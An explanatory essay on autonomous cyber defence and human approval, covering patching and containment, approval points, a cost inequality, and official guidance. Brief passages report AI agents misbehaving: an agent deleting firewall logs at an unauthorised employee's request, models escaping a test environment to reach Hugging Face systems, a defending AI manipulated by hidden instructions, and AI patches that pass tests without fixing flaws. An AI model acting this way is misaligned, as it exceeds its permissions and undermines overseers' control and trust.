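# Autonomous cyber defence: should AI patch software and contain attacks without human approval?

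## What autonomous cyber defence does, and where human approval enters

Autonomous cyber defence uses software to protect computers and networks with little or no human direction. The software's two main jobs are repairing programs, by finding flaws and changing the code, and containing attacks, by cutting an infected machine off the network, disabling a stolen account or blocking hostile traffic. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two competitions for programs that find and repair flaws unaided. Commercial products already isolate machines on customers' networks before anyone has looked at the alert.

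The term "autonomous cyber defence" has no settled meaning. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) separates autonomy for detection (spotting and analysing attacks) from autonomy for action (responding to them), and found that researchers had largely neglected action. Its example is a Russian program that erased computers in Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed the program and published the means to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian machines at least a month into the war.

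When a problem is detected, a person usually decides whether to act on it. An approval point is a step where someone must agree before the defence continues, and much of the argument over autonomous defence is about which of these points to remove. Two invented cases, a repair and an intrusion, show where they occur.

### From a flaw to a repaired server

Suppose a web server, the program that sends web pages to visitors' browsers, mishandles one line of the requests it receives. The line gives the length of the message that follows. If the number is negative, the server reserves too little memory for the message and overwrites whatever is stored in the adjacent memory. An attacker who chose the message carefully could take control of the machine.

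A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner does not want. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, has collected broader definitions from NIST, the US standards agency, that include weak procedures as well as weak code. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software meant to remove the vulnerability.

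A researcher finds the flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of varied inputs to make it fail. A stray write to memory often does no visible harm at first, so the researcher has built the server with a sanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors as they happen. After some hours, a request with a length of minus one triggers the sanitizer and the server stops. That request is the proof of vulnerability, or PoV. It shows that the flaw is real, though an exploit that took over the server would need more work.

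For now the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no patch for the server's owner to install. Usage varies a little, as NIST's *zero day attack* defines the attack as one that uses a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Red Hat's *Explaining Security Lingo* applies "zero-day" to a published flaw that has no patch.

The rest of the path follows the published procedures of the volunteers who maintain the Apache HTTP Server, a widely used web server. The researcher writes to a private mailing list. Under the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Project Security for Committers*, the project team then investigates the report and accepts or rejects it. **Accepting the finding** is the first approval point.

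A developer now writes a patch that refuses any request with an invalid length. The developer tests it by sending the PoV again, to confirm the server survives, and by running the test suite, a collection of automatic checks that the program still behaves as it should. A patch can pass both and still be wrong, because the tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

The next step is **accepting the code change**. The Apache HTTP Server Project lets its developers make ordinary changes to the current version and review them afterwards. A change to an older version needs at least three binding votes in favour and no vetoes. Any voting member can veto it by giving a reason, and nobody can overrule the veto.

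**Releasing** the new version takes another vote. At least three members of the management committee must support it, with more votes for than against, and no single member can veto a release. The Apache HTTP Server Project recommends running the test suite on the candidate, and has preferred to run the candidate on the foundation's own website for 48 to 72 hours before the vote. Scripts do most of the remaining work. They build the files, sign them with the release manager's key, draft the announcement and prepare the email that calls the vote. The process is already heavily automated, but it deliberately stops partway through for approval. The instructions mark one command as the point of no return, and the release manager can reverse everything before it.

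Once the patch is released, the flaw becomes an n-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed and patched but not yet fixed on every machine. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. For that reason, the Apache HTTP Server Project holds back the code of a security fix until it can publish the full details with it. Releasing the code alone would help skilled analysts find the weakness but leave ordinary users unaware that they needed to act.

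Nothing has yet changed on any user's machine. **Installing** the update is a separate decision, traditionally made by whoever runs the server, but many users no longer make it. Since version 18.04, the standard desktop and server editions of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, have included a tool that installs security updates daily, according to Ubuntu's *Security updates*. Ubuntu's *Automatic updates* explains that any update to a running system might break something, but Ubuntu judges that risk smaller than the risk of leaving a security hole open.

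Even this default is not fully automatic. A running program can keep using the old version of a shared component in memory until it restarts. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has restarted most affected services automatically, but it reboots the machine only if the administrator has enabled that setting. Administrators can also exempt a critical service from restarts or block updates to particular software.

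From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will set a similar default by requiring manufacturers, where applicable, to ship products with automatic security updates switched on. Users must have an easy way to opt out and an option to postpone updates. The act's preamble excludes products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, including equipment for professional networks and especially for critical and industrial sites, where an update could interfere with operations.

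Automatic installation removes only the owner's approval. The Apache committee still votes on the release, and Ubuntu still publishes the update through its own channels. An owner who leaves the default on relies on those earlier decisions.

AI systems can now do much of the work that leads up to those decisions. Over three days in August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation scanned 230 code repositories with Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The findings came with draft patches, according to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026). Each project's committee still assesses the findings, decides what they mean for the code and makes repairs on its own timetable.

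### From an alert to an isolated laptop

In the second case, an employee of a small accounting firm opens an attachment and unknowingly starts a hostile program. The program copies the passwords saved on the employee's laptop and tries to log in to the firm's file server with one of them. Endpoint security software, which runs on each laptop, phone or server and monitors the programs there, raises an alert.

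If the firm keeps a person in charge of the response, an analyst reads the alert and must check whether it is a false positive, meaning legitimate activity that a defence tool treats as an attack. For example, a technician who uses a stored password to move files between machines can look much like an intruder. If the attack is real, the analyst decides whether to contain the device, the account or both. **Containing the device** means blocking the laptop's traffic so that the intruder can't control it or use it to reach other machines. **Containing the account** means disabling the employee's login, which the intruder may already be using on another machine.

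Microsoft's Defender for Business reverses the order by containing the attack first and leaving people to decide when to end the containment. As soon as it detects an attack by a human intruder, it blocks the device's incoming and outgoing communication and disconnects the user's current sessions on that device. It also opens an incident file for the firm's staff, who review what happened and release the device or account when they are satisfied. Only staff with the security administrator role can release either one. The function is included in the product and is on by default.

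Customers of Defender for Endpoint, a related product, can choose how much it does without human approval. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* explains that full automation applies remedies to anything the software classifies as malicious, while semi-automation applies some remedies and holds others for approval. Microsoft recommends full automation and had made it the default for new customers by early 2021. SecurityWeek reported that the company's reasons included better detection of malicious software and the option to undo any remedy. That option is a safeguard for a laptop, although the employee still loses working time before the connection is restored.

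### What "without approval" means at each point

Someone who favours defence "without human approval" might have any of six different permissions in mind.

| Approval point | Who decides in the two cases | What happens without that decision | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the finding | The project's security team | An automatic check, such as a repeatable crash, settles that the flaw is real | Wasted work; no user's machine changes |
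| Accepting the code change | Developers with a binding vote | A patch enters the source code once it passes the tests | A fault in the code, which someone may still catch before release |
| Releasing | The project's management committee | The new version goes out to the public as soon as it is ready | A fault on offer to every user at once |
| Installing | The owner or administrator of each machine | Running software changes at a time the owner did not pick | A service that fails, perhaps on many machines the same day |
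| Containing a device | The firm's analyst | The machine loses its connections on the strength of an alert | One user, or one server, offline until somebody releases it |
| Containing an account | The firm's analyst | The user loses access on the strength of an alert | Every task that depends on the account stops |

The harm from a mistake also depends on the machine. Wrongly isolating an accountant's laptop disrupts one person's work for an afternoon, while the same action on the server that takes customers' payments can stop a business.

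The approvals on the repair path happen in sequence, so each later one is a chance to catch mistakes that an earlier one missed. Removing one leaves the rest in place, which is why people who would never accept automatic release can tolerate automatic installation. If a project dropped all four, a machine-written patch might get no human review until a customer's server had failed.

Organisations can also bypass an approval without abolishing it. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) speculate that organisations could use AI agents to find and patch flaws in software they buy, without waiting for the vendor's fix. The customer would then consent to a change that the vendor had never seen. They note that it remains unclear whether such patches would be correct and compatible, and who would be liable for them.

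### Automated and autonomous

Whether a person approves an action is separate from how the software arrives at it. For example, a rule might disconnect any laptop on which a program encrypts a hundred files in a minute. The rule's author has fixed both the trigger and the response. Another system might receive the same alert, read the laptop's logs, and then choose whether to stop the program, reset a password, isolate the machine or wait for more evidence.

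The rule is automated and the second system is autonomous, under a distinction that Mayoral-Vilches (2025) adopts from robotics in *Cybersecurity AI*. Automation executes predefined tasks, while an autonomous system adapts its actions to situations its designers did not program. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) draws a similar distinction between predefined rules and adaptive behaviour.

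A system can follow fixed rules or work out for itself what to do, and either kind can act with or without human approval. Ubuntu's updater follows fixed rules and acts without asking. Claude Mythos 5 found the flaws in Apache's code through its own analysis, but its patches wait for a committee's approval. Microsoft's containment is partly rule-based, because AI models help detect the attack but the responses come from a short list that Microsoft drew up beforehand.

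Published scales of autonomy tend to merge the two questions. In *Self-healing by design*, for instance, 

a 2026 paper on systems that recover from attacks by themselves, a system of low autonomy may only keep logs, one of medium autonomy may make limited configuration changes but needs approval for several other actions, and one of high autonomy may act and adapt alone. Mayoral-Vilches uses six levels, from 0 to 5, and rules out the top one for any system in which a person holds a veto.

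Mayoral-Vilches uses that standard to dispute the marketing of XBOW, an AI system that topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws to companies. XBOW's makers called it fully autonomous, but their security team reviewed its reports before submission. The worry is that buyers who believe the label may stop supervising a tool that still needs supervision.

The definition also determines which systems count as already in use. Lohn and colleagues found in June 2023 that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally, although Microsoft had made automatic remedies its default more than two years earlier. They were looking chiefly at agents that learn by trial and error which defensive action to take, rather than products with a fixed list of responses.

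A person who switches on the hundred-files rule has in effect approved each later disconnection in advance, because the rule specifies exactly when it will happen. With a system that picks its own response, the person has approved a range of actions and has to trust the system to choose well within that range.

Builders of defensive AI agents have mostly been unwilling to let them act without human approval. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places most offensive agents at Level 3, full autonomy on its scale, and finds that they largely operate without human approval. Defensive agents are mostly spread over Levels 0 to 2, with only a small minority at Level 3. Part of the gap probably comes from where the agents run. Offensive agents often work in sealed test environments, where a mistake harms nobody, while a defensive agent's mistake on a live network can disconnect the people it protects.

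## The case for letting AI act without approval

The case for removing human approval is that waiting for a person now does more harm than the mistakes the person would catch. It has four premises:

- Attackers act faster than people can decide.
- AI finds more flaws than people can review.
- A reviewer who can't check the work adds delay without adding safety.
- A wrong defensive action usually costs less than a successful attack.

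Michael Frank gives one of the fullest versions of the argument in a May 2026 essay for The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. Frank is deputy chief technology officer of the US Department of the Navy but wrote in a personal capacity. He explicitly limits his case for autonomy to decisions in which the difference in speed between attacker and defender determines the outcome.

### Attackers act faster than people can decide

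Frank starts from a military model of decision-making with four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. AI can cut the time needed for the first two to almost nothing. In the accounting firm's case, software could notice the stolen password and gather the relevant logs within seconds. But if an analyst must approve disconnecting the laptop, the response still has to wait for the analyst. An attacker who lets software run all four steps avoids that delay.

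Advocates support this premise with measurements of attack speed. Frank cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, which shows that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed exploit fell from about a year in 2021 to under a day in 2026. CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they controlled to another. In AFCEA's *The Intent Architect*, a 2026 prize essay, the technology journalist David Geer imagines an intruder stealing a company's data during the 20 minutes an overloaded analyst needs to assess the alert.

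Attackers can also adopt new tools sooner than defenders. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, argues that this is because failure harms attackers less. An attacker who launches a thousand machine-written exploits still benefits if only three work. One bad change by a defender may stop the business, so companies put changes through testing, compliance checks and several layers of approval.

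Frank also cites the 2025 essay by Schneier, Adkins and Evron, available on Schneier on Security. It supports the premise about speed, since its authors argue that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch once a flaw is known. But the essay does not recommend dropping human approval. It sketches four possible developments:

1. AI makes individual vulnerability researchers more productive.
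2. Organisations start to run vulnerability research as a routine operation.
3. AI finds and repairs flaws while software is still in development.
4. Customers patch vendors' software themselves.

Schneier, Adkins and Evron expect the last of the four steps to increase security, but they call all four speculation and do not say who would approve the patches.

Schneier was more guarded when writing alone six months later. CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) describes self-repairing networks as part of a "truly optimistic future". Schneier doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair often requires broader testing and a better understanding of the whole system. Schneier suggests that if repairs prove unreliable, AI could instead block hostile inputs before they reach the vulnerable program. With either approach, attackers might manipulate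 the defending AI, for example by hiding instructions in text it reads.

### AI finds more flaws than people can review

Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its Claude model had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, as Frank notes. XBOW's system submitted over 1,000 reports of flaws in a few months of 2025. Someone has to read each report, decide whether the flaw is real and judge the repair.

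A small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. If a team can review ten patches a day but receives twelve, 60 will be waiting after 30 days. A new patch will then wait six days, even if its review takes less than an hour.

Alerts pile up in the same way. Geer proposes in AFCEA letting AI handle the 90% of threats that follow known patterns, leaving analysts the 10% that may point to a skilled intruder, but gives no source for that split. Gonen Fink of the security company Palo Alto Networks similarly says in CRN that the response to known threats could become fully autonomous while people look at the new ones.

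The volume of findings creates the most work at the first approval point, accepting the finding, where a mistake does the least harm. It is therefore a stronger argument for automating the sorting of reports than for releasing patches that nobody has read. A project could automate that first step so that its reviewers can spend their time on the repairs.

### A reviewer who can't check the work only adds delay

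Frank asks what people do when they approve an AI system's decision. Reviewers who repeat the AI's analysis give up most of the time it saved, while those who don't have little basis for approving the result. Under pressure, they end up rubber-stamping whatever they receive. The organisation then responds more slowly and still runs the risk that review was supposed to reduce.

Frank's first example is a report by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli military operators in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, approved targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender without time to verify them. In the second, which involved no AI, Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain cloud systems for the US government and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and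 often didn't understand what they were entering.

Both examples show that people can approve actions without really checking them, but neither involves a defence tool. The escort programme also failed partly because Microsoft chose reviewers who were less skilled than the people they supervised, and a company could respond by hiring more skilled reviewers.

A review may also be useful even if the reviewer doesn't repeat the AI's work. Finding the web server's flaw took hours of fuzzing, but a developer needs only a minute to read a patch that rejects negative lengths. An analyst may not be able to work out why the software flagged a machine, but may know that the machine runs tonight's payroll. The rubber-stamp argument is strongest where checking an action takes about as much skill and time as working it out, as with a long patch to unfamiliar code.

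Frank accepts part of this. Some reviewers catch errors the AI missed, including obvious ones, and their corrections can help improve the system. Frank therefore advises organisations either to make the review genuine, by slowing the system down or narrowing its task, or to admit that the decision is already autonomous and design their controls to match. In the second case, more of the responsibility for a mistake falls on the people who built the system and set its permissions, and less on the operator who clicked "approve".

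### A wrong action usually costs less than an attack

The advocates offer less evidence for this premise than for the others. Frank argues that autonomy is easier to accept in computer networks than in weapons, because a failure compromises a network rather than destroying a building. This shows only that mistakes are less serious in cyber defence than in war. A company deciding whether to drop human approval needs to compare the loss from a wrong disconnection or patch with the loss from the attack it was meant to stop.

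Paul Nguyen of Permiso, an identity security company, tells CRN that security staff worry about being fired for taking down the chief executive's email. This might be one reason companies wait too long to act, since an employee who disconnects the wrong account takes the blame personally, while the whole company shares the loss from a slow response. Nguyen wants companies to accept more risk of disruption and give security teams more power to act. That would make sense if fear for their jobs is holding the teams back, but less so if the disruption would be severe.

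The harm from a mistaken automated action can be severe. Ellis accepts that attackers are faster than defenders but warns that one bad patch can stop payroll and one badly chosen containment action can take a hospital offline. Even if the action were later undone, the hospital would already have lost hours of service.

### Who makes the case, and what they would still hold back

Many of the people making this argument sell the products they recommend. Seven of the eight experts CRN quotes work for companies that make or resell security products, including Permiso, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. One of the seven, Dov Yoran, says that people can't keep up with "machine-powered attacks". He runs Command Zero, which sells an AI system for investigating attacks. The eighth expert works for PricewaterhouseCoopers, which advises companies on cyber risk.

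In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Curt Aubley (2026), the chief executive of Sevii, promotes a product category called autonomous defence and remediation, in which software acts "without waiting for human approval at every step". But the customers he describes only let the software repair low-risk machines by itself, and require human approval before it isolates, restarts or patches a high-value system.

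Frank, who sells nothing of the kind, is also cautious. Frank's essay warns that full autonomy without enough trust risks catastrophic error, and finds that the evidence needed for trust does not yet exist for most of the autonomous systems now in use or under consideration. It calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from wide ones. These advocates share the claim that, for some actions, waiting for approval does more harm than it prevents.

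### The argument as an inequality

That claim can be written as a comparison of two expected losses. Suppose a proposed action, such as a patch or a disconnection, must wait T hours for approval. If successful attacks occur at an average rate of h per hour, the chance of at least one during the wait is 1 − e^(−hT). The expected loss from waiting is that chance multiplied by A, the loss from a successful attack.

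What approval buys is the chance to stop a wrong action. The action is wrong with probability q, the reviewer catches a share c of wrong actions, and a wrong action costs W. Review therefore saves c × q × W on average. The wrong actions that the reviewer would miss happen in either case, so they cancel out. Acting at once is the better choice if

**(1 − e^(−hT)) × A > c × q × W**

The values in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

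| Term | Meaning | Invented value | What the advocates claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | Successful attacks per hour while the system is unprotected | 0.02 | High, because attackers use AI |
| T | Hours spent waiting for approval | 12 | Long, because people decide slowly and findings outnumber reviewers |
| A | Loss from a successful attack | $1 million | Usually larger than W |
| c | Share of wrong actions a reviewer catches | 0.6 | Low where reviewers can't check the work |
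| q | Chance that the action is wrong | 0.05 | Falling, in Frank's view, as AI makes fewer errors |
| W | Loss from a wrong action | $2 million | Usually smaller than A |

With these values, the chance of a successful attack during the wait is about 21%, so waiting costs about $213,000. Review saves 0.6 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $60,000. The defence should therefore act at once, even though a wrong action here costs twice as much as an attack, contrary to the fourth premise. This is because a successful attack during the wait is about seven times as likely as a wrong action the reviewer would have caught.

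If the same patch goes to a company's whole fleet of machines at once, and a mistake would cost $20 million, review saves $600,000 and waiting is the better choice. With the other values unchanged, waiting becomes better when W reaches about $7.1 million.

Someone who favours immediate action can accept this method of calculation but dispute the inputs. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of wrong actions, reviewing the fleet-wide patch saves $200,000, slightly less than the delay costs, and if the reviewer catches none, any delay is a loss. If the patch spends six days in the queue described earlier, the expected cost of waiting rises to about $944,000, more than the $600,000 that even a good reviewer would save.

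Supporters of human approval can dispute the attack rate. A rate of 0.02 per hour means one successful attack every 50 hours on average, which might fit an exposed server with a flaw that attackers are already using. At a hundredth of that rate, a 12-hour wait costs about $2,400, and review is worthwhile even for the $2 million mistake.

The rate can be far higher when an intruder is already inside the network. If we assume a constant rate and use CrowdStrike's 29 minutes as the average time, an intruder has about an even chance of reaching a second machine during a 20-minute wait for approval. If reaching that machine leads to the $1 million loss, the wait costs about $500,000 on average. By the same formula, it can therefore make sense to disconnect a laptop immediately but hold a patch for review.

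T covers only the time that approval adds, so a company that spends two weeks testing a patch before installing it will gain little by removing a one-hour sign-off. The comparison also uses averages. A company that could survive a $1 million loss but not a $20 million one may have good reason to wait for approval even when the averages favour acting.

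## The case for keeping a person's approval

Supporters of human approval accept that AI can find flaws, sort alerts and suggest repairs. They object to letting it change a live system before someone who understands the consequences approves. Steve Durbin (2026) of the Information Security Forum, an association that advises companies on security, argues in *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* that keeping a human in the loop should be "the default setting for any AI that can act on your systems or data".

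Durbin worries mainly that a fully autonomous system bases its next decision on the results of its own actions. Suppose the software wrongly isolates a file server. Dozens of laptops then try repeatedly to reconnect, and the software misclassifies the burst of failed connections as a spreading attack and isolates the laptops too. An analyst could have stopped the process after the first mistake. Durbin adds that very few organisations can vouch for all the data their systems rely on, so the first mistake is plausible.

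### How organisations approve changes now

Most large organisations have a procedure for altering a running system, known as change management. An engineer files a request that lists the affected machines, the reason for the change, the tests already done and the steps for undoing it. The owner of the service approves the request, because they know what depends on those machines. A panel of managers and engineers also reviews the riskier requests.

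Staff try a change on test machines and then make it during a maintenance window, an agreed period such as 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. on a Sunday. Few people are using the service then, and the engineers who could reverse the change are on duty. If something breaks during the window, they know which change to suspect.

Techstrong Learning advertised a vendor-sponsored webinar, *Should You Allow Fully Autonomous AI Remediation?* (2026), warning that an AI agent that deploys code by itself breaks with decades of change-management practice. But change management has long allowed faster approval for some changes. Many organisations approve a routine type of change once, such as daily updates to a list of known malicious files, and staff or software then repeat it without asking again. In an emergency, one manager on call can approve a change within minutes and complete the paperwork later. The dispute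 is therefore partly about which AI actions are routine enough to approve in advance.

### The software may not know what a machine is for

Security software can detect which programs a machine runs and which addresses it contacts, but often not why. A hospital computer that sends large files to an unfamiliar address at night might be leaking patient records or sending scans to an on-call specialist. An account that opens every employee's file in an hour might be controlled by a thief or running the monthly payroll. In a chemical plant, an infected computer may also relay temperature readings to the controller, so disconnecting it could be more dangerous than leaving it connected for another ten minutes.

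AI tools can make the same kind of mistake about code. In May 2026, the team behind curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported on daniel.haxx.se that the project's security team accepted only one. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug.

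Official guidance is strictest for operational technology, the computers that run facilities such as dams, factories and water works. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of these systems without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They also say that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

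Where AI only gives advice, the agencies suggest passing its recommendations through the plant's existing change management. Operators should test a new system away from production equipment first, and be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also want people to stay involved to keep their skills, since staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the plant when the AI fails. The advice covers all uses of AI in a plant, not just security. The agencies list autonomous defence as an example of what AI systems do on the business networks above the plant's own.

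The best reply to the argument from context is that a company can write the context down by labelling the scanner and the payroll server once. The software can then check the labels at 3 a.m., when the analyst on duty may work for an outside firm and know neither machine. In guidance of 27 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, suggests using AI to interpret alerts in the context of an organisation's own systems.

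But labels help only if someone has recorded the machine, and the same guidance suggests using AI to find hidden or unmonitored equipment, which implies that many inventories have gaps. A label also won't show that a surgeon has borrowed a spare workstation for tonight's operation. This is therefore a much stronger argument for approval by someone who knows the machine than for approval by a distant analyst who sees only the same data as the software.

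### A wrong patch can end the search for the right one

An AI system might patch the web server from the earlier example by rejecting only a length of minus one, the value in the proof of vulnerability. The patch would pass every test and the software would close the report. A length of minus two would still overwrite memory, but the defenders would no longer be looking for the flaw. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found that some patches written by ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 passed tests without fixing the root cause.

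If a patch fixes only part of a flaw, a human reviewer might find the rest by asking why the server accepts a negative length at all. In *A human in control* (2026), Stenberg argues that human reviewers catch different mistakes than AI reviewers do and keep changes consistent with a program's design. Stenberg also wants to know how curl works, because understanding it makes later faults easier to diagnose. In a program that people will maintain for decades, even a correct patch makes the next repair harder if nobody has read it.

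But people write incomplete patches too, and Stenberg accepts that AI reviewers often find another problem or two after the humans have finished. That is a reason to use both human and AI reviewers. An incomplete patch may still protect users from the attack already in circulation, and a project could release it while keeping the vulnerability report open.

Reviewers' time is also scarce. In 2026 curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day on average, and Stenberg was worried about the team's health. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* quotes Mierczuk and colleagues' view that judging a patch for a complex flaw often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. If they are right, reviewing the AI's patch may not save work, and a skilled developer should sometimes write the patch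 instead.

### One mistake can reach every machine

Suppose a company has a hundred branches with one server each, and whoever decides whether to install a patch makes a damaging mistake 2% of the time. If a hundred administrators decide independently, about two branches lose their server on average, and the chance of losing ten or more is about 1 in 30,000. If one program decides for all of them, the average loss is still two servers, but the company has a 2% chance of losing all hundred at once.

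Durbin calls a defence without human oversight "a single point of systemic failure". This risk matters most to organisations that can cope with small failures but not with a widespread one. A company can send its customers to other branches if two servers break, but not if a hundred do.

A person's approval doesn't necessarily stop one mistake from spreading to many machines. Large companies rarely have many independent administrators. One manager often approves a patch for the whole fleet, and that manager's mistake spreads as far as an AI's would. Even separate administrators may all trust the same vendor's notes. A staged rollout limits the spread more directly by delivering a change to a growing share of machines with a check between stages, and software can run the checks. Human approval helps if the person insists on stages or notices that a proposed action covers far more machines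 than it should.

### Somebody has to answer for the change

Open-source projects have made accountability an explicit condition of using AI. In the Linux kernel's documentation, *AI Coding Assistants* allows only humans to add the signature that certifies a contributor's right to submit code. The person who signs must review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it, and the assistant "must never send anything itself". *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that the rules followed a 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers, who treated human accountability as non-negotiable.

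LLVM, which builds tools for turning source code into programs, likewise holds the contributor fully accountable and bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. Its main reason is to protect reviewers' time, since people who submit unread AI output leave the maintainers to check it. LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that maintains a set of build files. The project's council reviewed and approved the bot's task, much as a company approves a routine type of change.

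The law can also assign responsibility when nobody approved the action. Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts explains that a computer cannot be held accountable, so responsibility shifts to the people who built, modified or deployed it. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

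Responsibility is harder to settle when a vendor changes a customer's machines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. No AI system made the decisions, but the resulting lawsuits raise the question of who pays for a change the customer never approved. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability below $10 million. Delta complained that CrowdStrike had installed the update without staged deployment or Delta's "knowledge or consent", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

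In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge decided only that Delta's allegations, if true, could support those claims. The companies' contract and Georgia law may also limit any damages, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. In January 2026 a federal judge let Delta's passengers pursue some claims against the airline over their disrupted travel, Caulder (2026) reported in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*. A company that lets a vendor's software act without human approval could therefore be liable to its customers for the result and recover only part of the cost from the vendor.

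Requiring a person to sign off each change would leave a record of who agreed to what. This is useful when several AI agents share a task, because their scattered logs can make it hard to tell which one caused an error. A contract could do much of the same job by listing the actions the software may take alone, the testing the vendor must do and who pays for mistakes. A signature can even mislead people about who was responsible, because an analyst who approved an action without reviewing it is still named on the record if it fails.

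### Software with the power to act is a target

A program that can patch every machine or disable any account needs extensive permissions, and an attacker who gains control of it gains those permissions too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical company that lets an AI agent install patches and gives it broad power to alter files. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting evidence even though the employee had no authority to order it.

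The agencies recommend that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They also want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made that decision itself could be persuaded to skip approval. In July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Australian Signals Directorate renewed its call for clear approval points and reversible actions.

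In the firewall example, narrower permissions would be more reliable than approval. If the agent could not touch the logs, no reviewer would need to spot the bad request. Approval also fails if the attacker steals the reviewer's password or buries the request among a hundred ordinary ones. But approval is still useful because an agent that installs patches must be able to change programs. Narrower permissions can't remove all the danger, and a separate approval step is one more thing the attacker has to get past.

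### What supporters of approval would still automate

Few supporters of human approval want a person to approve every block. Security programs have long quarantined known malicious files without approval, and supporters object mainly to new kinds of action on important systems. Durbin accepts that automated containment can save a company in the first few seconds of an attack, provided that people can audit it and that it hands control to them when its confidence drops or the stakes rise.

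Official advice has the same exception, although its limits are unclear. Under the joint guidance published at the start of May 2026, organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and increase their autonomy in phases. Taken literally, this would exclude most work on a company's important servers. Later that month, the Australian Signals Directorate's own guidance allowed AI to carry out several prepared response plans at machine speed, with human oversight of high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, AI should propose a containment action and leave the decision to a person.

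The same Australian guidance calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", but permits autonomous actions that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Isolating the accountant's laptop fits both descriptions, because it changes the machine's state and an administrator can undo it in a minute.

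## The case for delegating within limits

A company can also decide in advance which actions its software may take alone and require approval for the rest. A person still makes the decision, but makes it before any attack and for a whole class of actions. Gibson (2026), in *Security teams can give AI more room to act*, writes that many security teams are now working out how far AI may respond without approval at each step.

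Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses the term "action envelope" for a permission that specifies what the software may do without prior approval and how far it may go. An accountable person sets the envelope. The software takes actions inside it immediately, and staff check a sample afterwards. Actions outside it need approval first, and the software can't take them if there is no time to ask.

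Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, apply the idea to a power grid. The software may cut off part of the computer network, reroute control traffic or block outside addresses. Except under emergency authority, it may not alter the protection relays, the devices that disconnect a power line when a fault occurs. Each permission has a time limit that only a person can extend. The software must also escalate to a person when any one of four measures crosses its threshold:

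**escalate if t > T, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X**

Here t is the time elapsed, and externality is the effect on other operators, such as a neighbouring grid. If the software breaches any one limit, it must work with reduced powers until a person responds, so high confidence can't compensate for a large effect on a neighbour.

### Whether the action can be undone

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes listing every change an action makes, then asking whether the AI could reverse each one in the same system with the powers it already has. Isolating a laptop passes this test because the AI can reconnect it. Purging a mailbox fails even if the company keeps backups, because a backup helps only if somebody saved it beforehand and it still exists.

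Other actions are harder to classify. Killing a suspicious program fails the test because restarting it doesn't restore its memory, which may have held the only evidence of the intruder's activity. Granting someone a permission passes, although withdrawing it later won't undo what they did with it.

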